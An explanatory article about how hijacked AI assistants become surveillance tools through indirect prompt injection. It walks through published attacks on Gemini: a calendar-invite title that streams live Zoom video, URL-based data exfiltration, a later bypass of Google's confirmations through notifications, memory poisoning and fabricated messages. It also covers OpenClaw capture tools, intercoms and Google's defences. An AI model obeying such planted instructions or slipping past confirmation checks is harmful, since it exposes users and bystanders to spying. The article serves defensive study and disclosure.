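# How ordinary AI assistant features become surveillance tools when the assistant is hijacked

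## What a hijacked assistant is and whom it can expose

In a 2025 experiment, a calendar invitation caused Google's Gemini assistant to stream live video from its user's phone camera to the invitation's sender. The invitation's title contained instructions for Gemini. After the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the phone opened Zoom and joined a meeting that the sender controlled. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe the experiment in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They ran it on their own accounts and reported it to Google, which has since added defences.

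An AI assistant (or agent) is a language model connected to tools, so it can act in apps and on devices as well as answer questions. A tool is a single action the assistant can call, such as reading notifications, opening a link or taking a photo. A hijacked assistant carries out an outsider's instructions with its user's permissions. Ordinary features such as joining a call, checking a location or forwarding a message become surveillance when someone other than the user decides when they happen and who receives the result.

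### How an assistant acts

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it supplies a list of tools. When the model's output names a tool, along with details such as a date or an address, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model then processes the whole text again and either calls another tool or gives its answer. In Gemini, according to Nassi and colleagues, a central model plans the steps and hands them to specialised agents for mail, calendar, files or home appliances, which send their output back to it.

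Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, Google's guide for programmers who want assistants to be able to use their apps, gives an everyday example. A user asks the assistant to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the mail app's search function, picks the ingredients out of Lisa's email, and calls a second function in the shopping app. Here the user wanted Lisa's words to affect what the assistant did in another app, but an attacker's words can affect it in the same way.

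*The Intelligent OS*, by Google's Matthew McCullough (February 2026), describes two ways for phone assistants to reach apps. An app's developer can publish functions for the assistant to call, as in the recipe example. Where no such functions exist, a framework can operate the app's screen for the user, with no extra code from the developer. The second method launched in March with six apps for rides, food and coffee. By November, Siddiqui (2026), in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, had found 134 apps on Google's list of permitted targets, though some did not yet work.

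On 17 November 2026 Google made Gemini's task-performing mode free in six countries (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Gemini can now phone businesses, book appointments and make purchases. People can text or email it requests without opening the app (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Gemini draws on data including emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards, and puts the intended audience in the hundreds of millions.

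### Why content can pass for a command

The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and an email that a tool has just fetched all reach the model as text in one shared space, the context. A secretary who finds an order inside a letter knows that it came from the letter's author, not the employer. A language model has no comparable boundary built in. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is because the model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. Developers can mark outside material as data and train models to give real instructions priority, but David C regards such measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not itself make one.

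Indirect prompt injection is the hiding of instructions in content the assistant reads, which it follows as if its user had given them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The applicant never touches the software, and the recruiter using it doesn't know that anything has happened.

In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) introduced the name "prompt injection" for examples by Riley Goodside in which a sentence submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. In those examples, the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page or email that someone else's assistant retrieves. The paper already named assistants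 that read email as targets and surveillance as a possible aim.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) write in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the change from direct to indirect injection turned the user from attacker into victim. With indirect injection, a single doctored page can affect everyone whose assistant retrieves it. Models that accept pictures and sound can pick up instructions from those too.

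People disagree about whether, or how fully, this can be repaired. Willison compared the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but seven months later he said it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of the time. David C also thinks a complete fix may never come.

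Models differ widely in how often they follow planted instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which such instructions presented a forbidden action as part of the user's own task. The twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and the fifteen flagship models in 19 per cent. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did. The test ran in a sealed environment, so these rates leave out any other defences a finished product has. A model that scored zero on this fixed set of attacks could still fail against a real attacker, who can keep rewriting the message. Still, the gap is wide enough that the choice of model matters, and Mellafe Zuvic suspects that busy commercial services tend to run on the cheaper ones.

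### Permissions belong to apps and carry no purpose

A model that follows the wrong instructions can do little harm if it can only write text. The harm depends on what the assistant can access and control, which on a phone depends largely on its permissions.

Android, Google's operating system for phones, grants permissions to individual apps. Android Developers' *Permissions on Android* distinguishes minor permissions, which an app receives on installation, from "runtime" permissions for things like location, the camera and the microphone, for which the phone prompts the user. According to Android Authority's guide to the settings, the user can typically allow access while the app is in use, have the phone ask every time, or refuse. Google advises developers to request only the permissions a task needs, to wait until the user starts that task, and to give a reason. Android Developers' *Request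 runtime permissions* cites research that people are much more comfortable with a request when they know why the app is making it.

But this is advice to developers about good practice. When a person grants an app microphone access for one purpose, such as dictating a message, the system records only that the app may use the microphone.

With a conventional app the gap is usually tolerable, because the developer's code fixes in advance what the app will do with the microphone. An assistant's use of the microphone depends on whatever text is in its context at that moment. A hijacker can therefore use the access that the account holder already granted to a legitimate app, without having to find a flaw in the operating system or get a malicious program installed, as phone spyware often requires.

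An assistant's own list of permissions can also understate its reach. In the Zoom experiment, the assistant opened an app that already had access to the camera. Android's newer system for publishing app functions similarly lets an assistant with one permission discover and run functions that other apps have made available, though in May 2026 Google was still restricting it to a limited set of apps and assistants. Working out what an assistant could reveal therefore requires checking its permissions and those of every app it can open or operate.

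The attack can still fail, because the planted instructions have to get past the model's training, the company's filters and any confirmation, which is a request for the account holder to approve a specific action before it goes ahead. McCullough wrote that Gemini alerts users before completing sensitive tasks, such as a purchase, but someone using the assistant for surveillance doesn't need to buy anything.

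### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure a "confused deputy," after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

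Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user and some from the company, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a given action. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy stressed that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when they gave the compiler the extra permission. The same can happen to an assistant that summarises calendars well if a later update lets it open other apps, even though nobody has introduced a bug in the usual sense.

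Hardy's remedy was to combine a file's name with the authority to write to it. A user would give the compiler the right to write to a particular file, and the compiler would have to use that right and no other. This works for a compiler because its programmers can keep the two sources of authority separate. But David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it mixes them internally, and that dependable limits must come from ordinary software outside the model.

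That software often checks little. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits that developers use to build agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the model may call, but none, by default, checks each call and its details against a policy before running it. For example, a developer could allow an assistant to start video calls, but the toolkit would not by default check whether it may start a particular call at that moment with that person. Developers can add this check themselves. The audit did not cover Gemini or any other phone assistant, so it shows only a common practice in building agents.

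*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" only for cases where a genuine user gets an agent to fetch something the user isn't allowed to see, as when an employee asks an office assistant for everybody's salary. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) stays closer to Hardy's usage and applies the term to any authorised program that an attacker induces to misuse its authority. The outsider with a calendar invitation fits only this wider definition. The narrower one is still relevant to shared homes, where a person may ask a common device for something that belongs to another resident.

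### Who is exposed

The account holder is the person whose assistant, accounts and permissions are being used, and most security research is about this person. Nassi and colleagues, for instance, listed what an attacker might want from a Gemini user: stored material such as emails, photos, contacts and files, and the user's current location, voice and image. They then graded each attack by its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects on the user. The grades don't include effects on other people, such as a flatmate who appears on camera during a Zoom call.

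People who share the home or the device, such as partners, children, lodgers or visitors, are exposed because cameras and microphones pick up whatever is near them. Some will have used the same tablet or spoken to the same speaker, and some will not know there is an assistant in the room. They were not asked for permission, because the prompt appeared only once, on someone else's screen.

Many more people appear in the data without being anywhere near the device, including Lisa with her noodle recipe, the other guests at a meeting, the people in a photo library and everybody in the address book. Android's documentation lists contact information among the user's "private user data", but most numbers in an address book belong to other people, who cannot withdraw a permission on a phone they do not own.

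A bystander is anyone other than the account holder whose voice, image, location or words the assistant can reach. Companies sometimes give bystanders notice. Newsroom America reported that when Gemini telephones a business, it discloses at once that it is an AI, and the business can opt out of such calls. Lisa has no equivalent notice or way to opt out, since an assistant can search her emails without her learning that the recipient uses one. A watcher may also be interested in a bystander rather than the account holder. Someone's messages are in their friends' mailboxes as well as their own, so a person who has avoided assistants altogether may still be within reach of several.

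### How an assistant comes to serve a watcher

An outsider can hijack an assistant by injection, which means getting a message, document or web page into the material the assistant reads. This requires neither the account holder's password nor their device. The account holder is present and signed in as usual, and the assistant acts under their name. "Outsider" here means someone outside the account, who may know the victim well. Nassi and colleagues suggested that a spouse or a boss might want to learn a user's location, and pointed out that a calendar setting that accepts invitations only from known senders would not stop them. Most of the evidence for this kind of attack comes from researchers' demonstrations. Nassi and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that few such attacks had been seen outside the laboratory, and thought this was one reason the industry rated the risk low.

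In an account takeover, the watcher obtains the password, or a token (the digital pass that keeps a device signed in), and gives orders as the account holder, so nobody has to deceive the model. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats token theft as a separate threat from the confused deputy, in which the agent has real authority but uses it in an unintended way. Filters that look for planted instructions won't catch a takeover, because it involves none. The thief also gains more than before, because an assistant attached to a stolen mailbox can search, summarise and act, whereas the thief once had to read the mail by hand.

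Someone with access to the device, such as a partner, a parent or an employer, may also switch on features that the phone's owner never looks at, or sign a household device into their own account. A forwarding rule, a shared location or a scheduled task can then give them standing access, which continues without any new decision. This can resemble stalkerware, software installed to monitor someone without their knowledge or consent, even though every component is a normal product doing what its settings allow. "Hijacked" is a loose word for such a case, since there may be no outsider in the technical sense. If the watcher is the account holder for the household's assistant, the person under surveillance is the bystander, and any request to confirm a sensitive action goes to the watcher.

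## How a received message leads to a surveillance action

In the Zoom experiment, an invitation led to live video in five steps: the invitation arrived, the user asked Gemini a routine question, the planted text entered the model's context, Gemini called a tool unrelated to the question, and another app acted with its own permissions. A safeguard at any of these steps could have stopped the attack.

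### The message arrives

Nassi and colleagues needed only the victim's Gmail address. They wrote their instructions in ordinary English and could put them in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document.

A calendar setting can keep some invitations out. Under the "From everyone" option in Google's *Manage your Calendar invitations*, every invitation sent to the user's own address appears on the calendar automatically. A stricter option admits only known senders. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) lists these as including anyone in the user's contacts or company domain, and anyone the user has interacted with before, so the option does little against a spouse or a boss. It can also reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Nassi and colleagues expect this to deter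 people from using the option, and it could cause further trouble for someone quietly cutting ties with an abusive ex.

Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, contends in WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) that the researchers had changed the default setting for invitations. The researchers replied that some of their attacks had arrived by email or document. They had also launched the Zoom attack from the subject line of an email, which no calendar setting would have blocked. Gmail's filters stop more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, according to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), but a single message from a familiar address may not resemble any of those.

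Once delivered, the planted text can lie dormant in a mailbox or calendar until the assistant fetches it, and then it takes effect. Brodt and colleagues call this "retrieval-dependent" persistence.

### The user asks a routine question

Nassi and colleagues call an attack triggered by a routine question "1/2-click", halfway between one that requires a mistake by the victim and one that requires no action. The victim only has to ask the kind of question people ask several times a day.

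Asking users to avoid this step would be unreasonable, since checking a calendar is what the assistant is for. Users can disconnect Gemini from their mail or calendar, and Nassi and colleagues recommend switching off whatever a person doesn't need. But the researchers put most of the responsibility on the company, because most users are not security experts and may not understand what they are permitting.

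Some assistants process incoming messages without being asked. Apple Intelligence, for example, summarises notifications as they arrive. Nassi and colleagues predicted that this could let an attack start without any action by the user, but they did not test it.

### The planted text enters the context

Gemini's design already limited what could reach the central model, which receives a specialised agent's output but not the rest of that agent's context. But a calendar agent outputs a list of event titles, and the attack was in a title, so it reached the central model as part of a correct answer to the question.

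A filter could catch the text before the central model acts on it. One kind is a classifier, a model trained to recognise planted instructions. Nassi and colleagues also want simple fixed rules, which they consider harder to fool than a trained model. One such rule would flag a calendar entry containing the special character used to summon another agent. Brodt and colleagues say that filters make an attack less likely to succeed but don't rule it out, and that they need regular updates as attackers find new wording.

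A more thorough remedy is to use one model for the user's request and another for outside content. Brodt and colleagues count this among the few measures that provide real prevention. However, developers have to redesign the product, and the assistant becomes less flexible in conversation because it can't freely mix what the user said with what it has read.

### Gemini calls a tool that the user did not ask for

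Only Gemini's central model can start another agent, and Google had measures to stop planted text from immediately triggering an unrelated agent. The attack bypassed these measures by planting an instruction for Gemini to carry out at a later turn of the conversation, when the action would appear to follow from something the user had said. WIRED reports that Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had demonstrated this weakness in Gemini in February 2024, a year before Nassi and colleagues took their findings to Google.

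This is a promising place for a check by ordinary software, because the assistant is about to open a video call when the user only asked what was on the calendar. In the plan-then-execute design that Brodt and colleagues describe, the assistant lists all its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside material. A plan for "what are my events?" would contain only a calendar lookup, so text in the calendar could not add a call to Zoom. That text could still affect the details of the permitted steps, and the protection weakens if it stays in the conversation while the assistant plans its response to the next request.

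Nassi and colleagues suggest running the same request with and without the outside data and comparing the results. If Gemini opens Zoom only after reading the invitation, the invitation caused the action, and the software should ask the user before continuing. They would also require confirmation whenever the assistant tries to start another agent or app after reading outside material, or to use several tools in a row for one request. These safeguards depend on the user understanding the question, so Brodt and colleagues class confirmation as a way to reduce risk rather than a guarantee.

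### Another app acts with its own permissions

On Android, Gemini's Utilities agent can open links and apps. It needed only a meeting link to start Zoom, which already had access to the camera. It could also open a web page on a server the researchers controlled. This alone gave them the phone's IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection, which they used to estimate the phone's location.

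Gemini also used the browser for exfiltration, which means moving data from the account or device to a place the attacker can read. It added private text to the end of a web address and then opened it, and the receiving server logged the address. In one test the address contained the titles of six of the user's meetings, and in another the subject of an email. The browser and Zoom both worked normally. These attacks worked only on Android, because they relied on the operating system letting the assistant start other apps.

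A user who had set Zoom's camera permission to "ask every time" should at least have seen a prompt from the phone. Restricting which links the assistant may open would also help. Nassi and colleagues propose a countdown with a cancel button before certain actions, but only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to stop the attack. The countdown also doesn't protect a flatmate who is in view of the camera but can't see the screen.

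They also want assistants to report their actions and offer a way to reverse them. That suits their smart-home examples, where the user can close a window that an attacker has opened. A user can also end a video call, but the person at the other end keeps whatever they have seen or recorded.

### The fourteen scenarios

The Zoom attack is one of fourteen scenarios in the paper, which covers Gemini on the web, Gemini's mobile app, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini. Nassi and colleagues sort the scenarios into five classes by how far the planted text reaches.

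| Class | What the planted text does | Scenarios, with the researchers' risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's answers within one conversation | Abusive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Adds something to the information Gemini saves about the user | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Makes the agent that read the message misuse its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
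| Automatic agent invocation | Makes Gemini start a different agent | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Makes Gemini open another app on the phone | Live video through Zoom (critical), theft of emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical), theft of meeting titles (very high), location by IP address (high), downloading a file (medium) |

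Nearly all the scenarios closest to surveillance are in the last class. Opening the windows partly belongs with them, since Nassi and colleagues rated its effect on privacy as critical because someone outside could then photograph the resident.

The count of fourteen is slightly generous because the paper doesn't describe a separate experiment for every scenario. For disinformation, the researchers relied on Rehberger's earlier work. They reasoned that phishing would work like their spam demonstration with a different link, and that an attacker could build a worm by sending the same email to stolen addresses. The paper does describe separate experiments for the video, location and data-theft scenarios.

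Brodt and colleagues, who include Nassi, later compared 36 incidents and studies, including the Zoom case, which they classed as spyware. They divide attacks into seven stages: getting in, overcoming the model's restrictions, looking around, persisting, taking remote control, spreading to other systems, and achieving the goal. The Gemini attacks went through five of these stages, but remote control was not one of them, so the attacker had to choose the outcome when writing the invitation and could not send new instructions afterwards. Only two of the 36 cases achieved remote control through prompts alone.

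Attacks in the comparison became more elaborate over time. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, but fifteen of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026 did. Brodt and colleagues selected prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the trend is better evidence of what is possible than of what ordinary users encounter.

### How the researchers scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues score an attack by combining its impact with its likelihood, a method they adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They grade the attack's financial, safety, operational and privacy effects, and the worst of the four grades sets its impact. Streaming video of the user has negligible financial and safety effects and a minor operational one, but a critical effect on privacy, so its impact is critical.

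Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The researchers scored the attack as they found it, then again assuming a set of defences was in place.

| Factor | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of GPUs, the processors used to run and train AI models) |
| Expertise | 2 (a competent hacker) | 1 (a specialist with a doctorate in AI) |
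| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (the inner workings of the defences) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a routine request) | 2 (a routine request) |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely", and a very likely attack with critical impact is a critical risk. An average from 0.6 up to 1.2 counts as "unlikely", which lowers the risk of video streaming to medium. The impact stays the same because the defences don't make a successful attack less harmful.

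A one-point increase in any one of the six factors would be enough to raise the average to 1.33, move the attack into the "moderately likely" category and return the risk to high. "Likelihood" is a misleading name for this average, which measures how easy an attack is but not how many people are trying it.

The paper's headline figure is that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list gives 71 per cent, or ten of fourteen (four critical, two very high and four high). The difference is unimportant. The headline figure probably counts video streaming twice, because the summary table has separate entries for the calendar and email versions. That would make eleven of fifteen, or 73 per cent, and a conference abstract by Nassi and colleagues mentions "15 different exploitations".

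The grading of location is a more serious problem. Nassi and colleagues rate the harm to privacy from learning a person's neighbourhood or town as only "moderate", from the theft of calendar entries as "severe", and from the theft of emails as "critical". This ranking may be fair for an average user whose town is no secret, but for someone who has fled a violent partner, the town may be the most dangerous information on the phone. If they had graded location as critical, the risk without defences would have risen from high to critical, and the risk with defences from low to medium. A single grade for each outcome can't capture this difference, because the harm depends on both the victim and the attacker.

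### Google's response in 2025

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to develop defences, met the researchers online in March, and publicly described its measures on 13 June. The researchers presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August. Wen told WIRED that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws and that the research had "accelerated" Google's defences.

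Google's measures cover several steps of the path. Classifiers scan emails and files for planted instructions and remove the affected material before Gemini answers. Google also adds text around the content to remind the model to keep to the user's task. Gemini removes suspicious links from its answers and does not load images from outside addresses, which attackers have used to send data out of other assistants. It asks for confirmation before some risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, and shows a notice when a defence has blocked something. Google also trained its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks.

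In its statement for the paper, Google wrote that it now required approval for potentially risky operations involving Workspace data, control of devices, or actions that cross from one application to another, as the Zoom attack does. Google said that it had rerun the researchers' prompts, with many variations, and found the defences robust, but it published no success rates. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working against Google's live products.

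### The same outcomes through message notifications

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports how Or Yair, one of the three researchers, then tested the new defences. This time the planted text arrived in a message notification, so calendar settings had no effect on the attack. Gemini can read notifications aloud on Android, which means an attacker can use any app that puts notifications on the phone, including WhatsApp, Signal, Slack, Instagram and ordinary text messages.

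The first study's method now failed every time. Yair got past the defences by arranging conversations in which a user's ordinary reply counted as approval for an action the user did not know about.

This restored most of the earlier outcomes. Gemini again joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video, opened web pages that revealed the phone's approximate location, downloaded files, and operated windows, lights and a boiler. For the Zoom demonstration, Yair simulated part of the web connection on the test phone instead of using a live website, so a real attacker would have had to set up that part.

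SafeBreach does not list the theft of emails and meeting titles among the recovered outcomes. One of Google's changes may explain this. Gemini appeared to refuse web addresses with extra data attached, which the first study had used to send out the titles.

Some of Yair's results were new. Yair made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory, which the first study had not managed. Because that memory belongs to the account, a message received on a phone could affect what Gemini does on the same person's tablet, computer or speaker. Yair also got Gemini to schedule a task that would read the user's recent messages every evening at eight. This gives ongoing access to the messages, although an attacker would need another step to receive them.

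An attacker could also make Gemini announce messages that nobody had sent. In one demonstration, Gemini said a named colleague had asked for research documents to be uploaded to a shared folder. The attacker didn't need to know any of the victim's contacts, because Gemini could take a name from real notifications on the phone. A driver who hears such a message from a trusted assistant has little reason to doubt it. The supposed sender isn't involved and may never find out.

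SafeBreach reported its findings to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had dealt with the attacks, and SafeBreach published the study on 3 June 2026. According to The Hacker News, the fix runs on Google's servers, so users don't need to install anything. Users can block this route entirely by disconnecting the Utilities app in Gemini's settings or revoking the Google app's permission to read notifications.

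### What the second study does to the score

Nassi and colleagues had assumed that an attacker facing good defences would need specialist expertise, a GPU cluster, detailed knowledge of how the defences worked, and several months. Yair had the expertise, and the time estimate was close, since the report to Google came about nine weeks after the company had described its measures. But Yair worked by trial and error without inside knowledge, and SafeBreach mentions no special equipment.

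The effect on the score is large. Suppose the attack still needs a specialist (1) and months of preparation (0), but only an ordinary computer (3) and a way to message the victim (2). With the other two factors unchanged, the average is 1.83, which counts as "likely" and raises the risk of video streaming from medium to very high. Even if the extra exchange with the user counts as an unusual interaction and lowers that factor to 1, the risk is still high.

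The original estimate applied to a particular combination of defences that the researchers had recommended, including comparing two runs and strictly limiting the use of several tools in a row. Google's defences only partly matched that list, so Yair's success does not prove that the recommended set would have failed. It does show that a company can add several layers of protection, test them against the known attacks and their variants, and still be vulnerable to a patient person with a phone.

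In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed that a calendar invitation could again make Gemini leak private meetings. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains that Gemini wrote summaries of the meetings into a new calendar event. Checks on web links don't prevent this, because the data leaves through the calendar.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes on behalf of Google's AI security team, which now presents injection as a continuing problem, not one "you 'solve' and move on". Google collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, generates variations on them, and uses these to retrain its classifiers and models. It keeps fixed rules on confirmations, links and combinations of tools in a central system, where staff can change them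 quickly without retraining a model. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates.

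## Cameras, microphones, screens and calls

In both Gemini studies, researchers obtained live video through a meeting app, but phones and home devices can pick up sound and pictures in several other ways. The table compares these and grades the evidence for each. "Demonstrated" means researchers made a real product do this. "Documented" means the maker describes the capability as a normal feature. "Plausible" means the parts exist, but it is an inference that an outsider could use them through a hijacked assistant.

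| Route | Ordinary use | What a watcher would gain | Who else is exposed | Limits that still apply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct capture tool | Asking the assistant for a photo or clip | A photo, or up to a minute of video with sound | Anyone near the device | Camera permission; on phones, the app must be open on the screen; 60-second clips | Documented; demonstrated in Chrome through a malicious extension |
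| Meeting app | Joining a video call from a link | Live video for as long as the call lasts | Anyone in view | The meeting app's own permission; a visible call screen | Demonstrated on Android |
| Phone or internet call | Talking to people; answering without touching the phone | Live sound from the room | People near the phone, or the person called | A visible call screen; automatic answering needs switching on | Documented; hijacking plausible |
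| Smart speaker intercom | Talking between rooms; checking on relatives | Live sound, and video on some devices | The household and its visitors | A light on the device; permission between separate accounts | Documented; hijacking plausible |
| Home camera or doorbell | Checking the house or the front door | A view of rooms, or of who comes and goes | Residents, visitors and passers-by | Whether the assistant can open the camera feed | Plausible |
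| Smart glasses | Asking about what the wearer sees | The wearer's view | Everyone in front of the wearer | A recording light; the maker's limits on capture | False answers demonstrated; hijacked capture plausible |
| Screen capture or history | Finding something seen earlier | Messages, passwords and documents, possibly going back months | Anyone whose words or pictures appear on the screen | Screen-recording permission; sign-in; blocks by individual apps | Documented; screenshots demonstrated in Chrome through a malicious extension |

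### Cameras the assistant controls directly

Some assistants can take pictures. OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, can pair with phones, laptops and other machines and use their hardware. According to OpenClaw's *Nodes*, WhatsApp and Telegram messages arrive at a central program, which can send commands to any paired device. A planted message could therefore, in principle, make the assistant take a photo with a camera in another room.

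OpenClaw's *Camera capture* describes a tool that can take photos with a phone's front camera, back camera, or both in turn. It can also record clips, which by default last three seconds and include sound. On a Mac, the assistant can turn and zoom some attached cameras.

The person running OpenClaw has to enable capture, and the operating system still asks for permission to use the camera and microphone. On iPhones and Android phones, the app must also be open on the screen, so a capture request fails while the owner is using another app. The Linux version doesn't have to be open on the screen, because it runs as a background service and can run on a machine without a screen.

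OpenClaw limits clips to 60 seconds, which its documentation explains as a way to keep the data small enough to send between devices, not as a privacy protection. A hijacked assistant could request one clip after another, but it would still have to send each file to the watcher, which gives ordinary software a second chance to stop the attack.

The Gemini side panel in Google's Chrome browser can use the camera and microphone, take screenshots and read local files to help with complex tasks. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that a browser extension with only basic permissions could insert its own code into the panel and use all of these capabilities. The user only had to click the Gemini button for the extension to be able to turn on the camera and microphone without asking for consent.

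The same extension could alter the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, but this gave it no special access. The danger came from the privileges Chrome gave the panel. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. The attack did not use prompt injection, and the victim had to install a malicious extension or already have one that an attacker had taken over.

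### Why opening a trusted app can reach further

Removing Gemini's own access to the camera would not have prevented the Zoom attack, because the attack relied on Zoom's camera permission.

A meeting app also avoids some of the limits on a direct capture tool. Requiring the app to be in the foreground offers little protection, because the assistant can put it there by opening a link. The 60-second limit doesn't apply, since meetings often last an hour. The attacker also doesn't need a separate exfiltration step, because the link determines who receives the video and Zoom starts sending it as soon as the call begins.

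The attacker has to assume that the victim has Zoom and has given it access to the camera. Brodt and colleagues found no reconnaissance stage in this attack, meaning that the planted text was not used to check what was on the phone first. If either assumption was wrong, the attempt would presumably have failed. But Zoom is common enough to make this a reasonable gamble, and an attacker who knows the victim may already know which apps they use.

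The call is also visible on the phone, and a person who has just typed a question to Gemini is probably looking at the screen. Nassi and colleagues also included Google Assistant among their targets for video streaming, and a person who talks to it while cooking is less certain to notice, since the phone may be propped up across the kitchen.

### Calls that need no one to answer

Because a camera command has a name, a phone maker can treat it as exceptional by switching it off by default, asking for approval each time, and limiting how long it lasts. Calls are much harder to restrict because calling is a phone's normal purpose. People expect a call to start quickly, continue while the screen is off, and last as long as they like.

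A call also transmits sound live from the microphone. It doesn't have to create a file, so a filter that looks for recordings leaving the device has nothing to inspect. The phone may log the call, but the account holder can't learn from the log what the other person heard. The most useful things to check are the number and who started the call. Letting the assistant call only saved contacts would stop some strangers, but would do little about a watcher who is in the address book.

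Someone usually has to answer a call before the caller can hear anything. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes a setting that makes the phone answer by itself after a delay the user chooses, and the sound can be sent to the phone's speaker. iDownloadBlog's *How to set your iPhone to automatically answer phone, FaceTime, WhatsApp* adds that the setting covers FaceTime video calls and internet calls from apps such as WhatsApp. With the setting on, anyone who called could hear the people near the phone, including those who didn't know it was on.

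Automatic call answering is important for people who cannot easily touch a screen. Since iOS 16, users have been able to turn it on and off by asking Siri, Apple's voice assistant. iDownloadBlog's *Siri in iOS 16, watchOS 9 can toggle the iPhone’s auto-answer calls* quotes Colin Hughes, a disabled user who had campaigned for this. Hughes found it ironic that people had to touch the screen to control a feature meant for those who couldn't. Hughes also didn't want to leave automatic answering on all the time or ask a carer each time to change it.

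Requiring a tap to confirm the change would be a poor safeguard, because it would bring back the problem that the voice command solved. A spoken confirmation, or a clear reminder that automatic answering is on, would be fairer to these users. Apple documents the setting and iDownloadBlog describes the voice command, but it is only plausible that planted text could make an assistant change the setting before an attacker calls. A person with access to the phone could change it by hand.

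Assistants can also place calls. If an assistant starts an ordinary call from the phone, the person at the other end hears the room. OpenClaw's *Voice call plugin* instead places calls through commercial telephone services and the assistant does the talking, so the call need not pick up anything from the account holder's home. The person who answers is the most exposed, because the plugin can transcribe the conversation as it happens. For example, a hijacked assistant could phone a victim's mother and ask where the victim is staying. This too is only plausible. OpenClaw disables incoming calls by default and lets the user limit them to approved numbers, but these settings do not protect the people the assistant calls.

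### Intercoms and overheard commands

Amazon's Echo speakers have an intercom feature called Drop In. Amazon's *How Does Drop In Work with Alexa?* explains that the receiving device's light pulses green and the audio or video connection begins automatically, so nobody in the room has to accept the call.

The limits on Drop In calls depend on whether the two people share an Amazon account. If their accounts are separate, both must first give permission, and according to Amazon's *Use Alexa to Drop In with Your Voice*, the caller cannot choose which of the other person's devices connects. Within one household account, the caller can choose a room or connect to every supported device except those set to Do Not Disturb. A group call reaches the account's devices wherever they are. If one partner moves out and takes a speaker that is still registered to the shared account, the other may be able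 to listen in on the new home.

Supporters and critics of Drop In both focus on its automatic connection. Digital Trends' *Alexa’s controversial drop-in feature could be critical to saving lives* describes using it to check on the cats and talk to a fiancée, then valuing it more after a relative's health scare. The automatic connection makes Drop In useful when someone has fallen and can't reach a phone. Cult of Mac's *Amazon’s Drop In basically turns Apple FaceTime bug into a feature* compares it to a flaw that let FaceTime callers listen to people without their knowledge. Apple considered that flaw serious enough to disable group calls until it had a fix. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Amazon, since Drop In is optional and shows a light. But a visitor may not notice the light or know what it means, and has no say in whether the household turned the feature on.

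An outsider might be able to use injection to make an assistant start a Drop In call, but someone who already belongs to the household account can start one without it.

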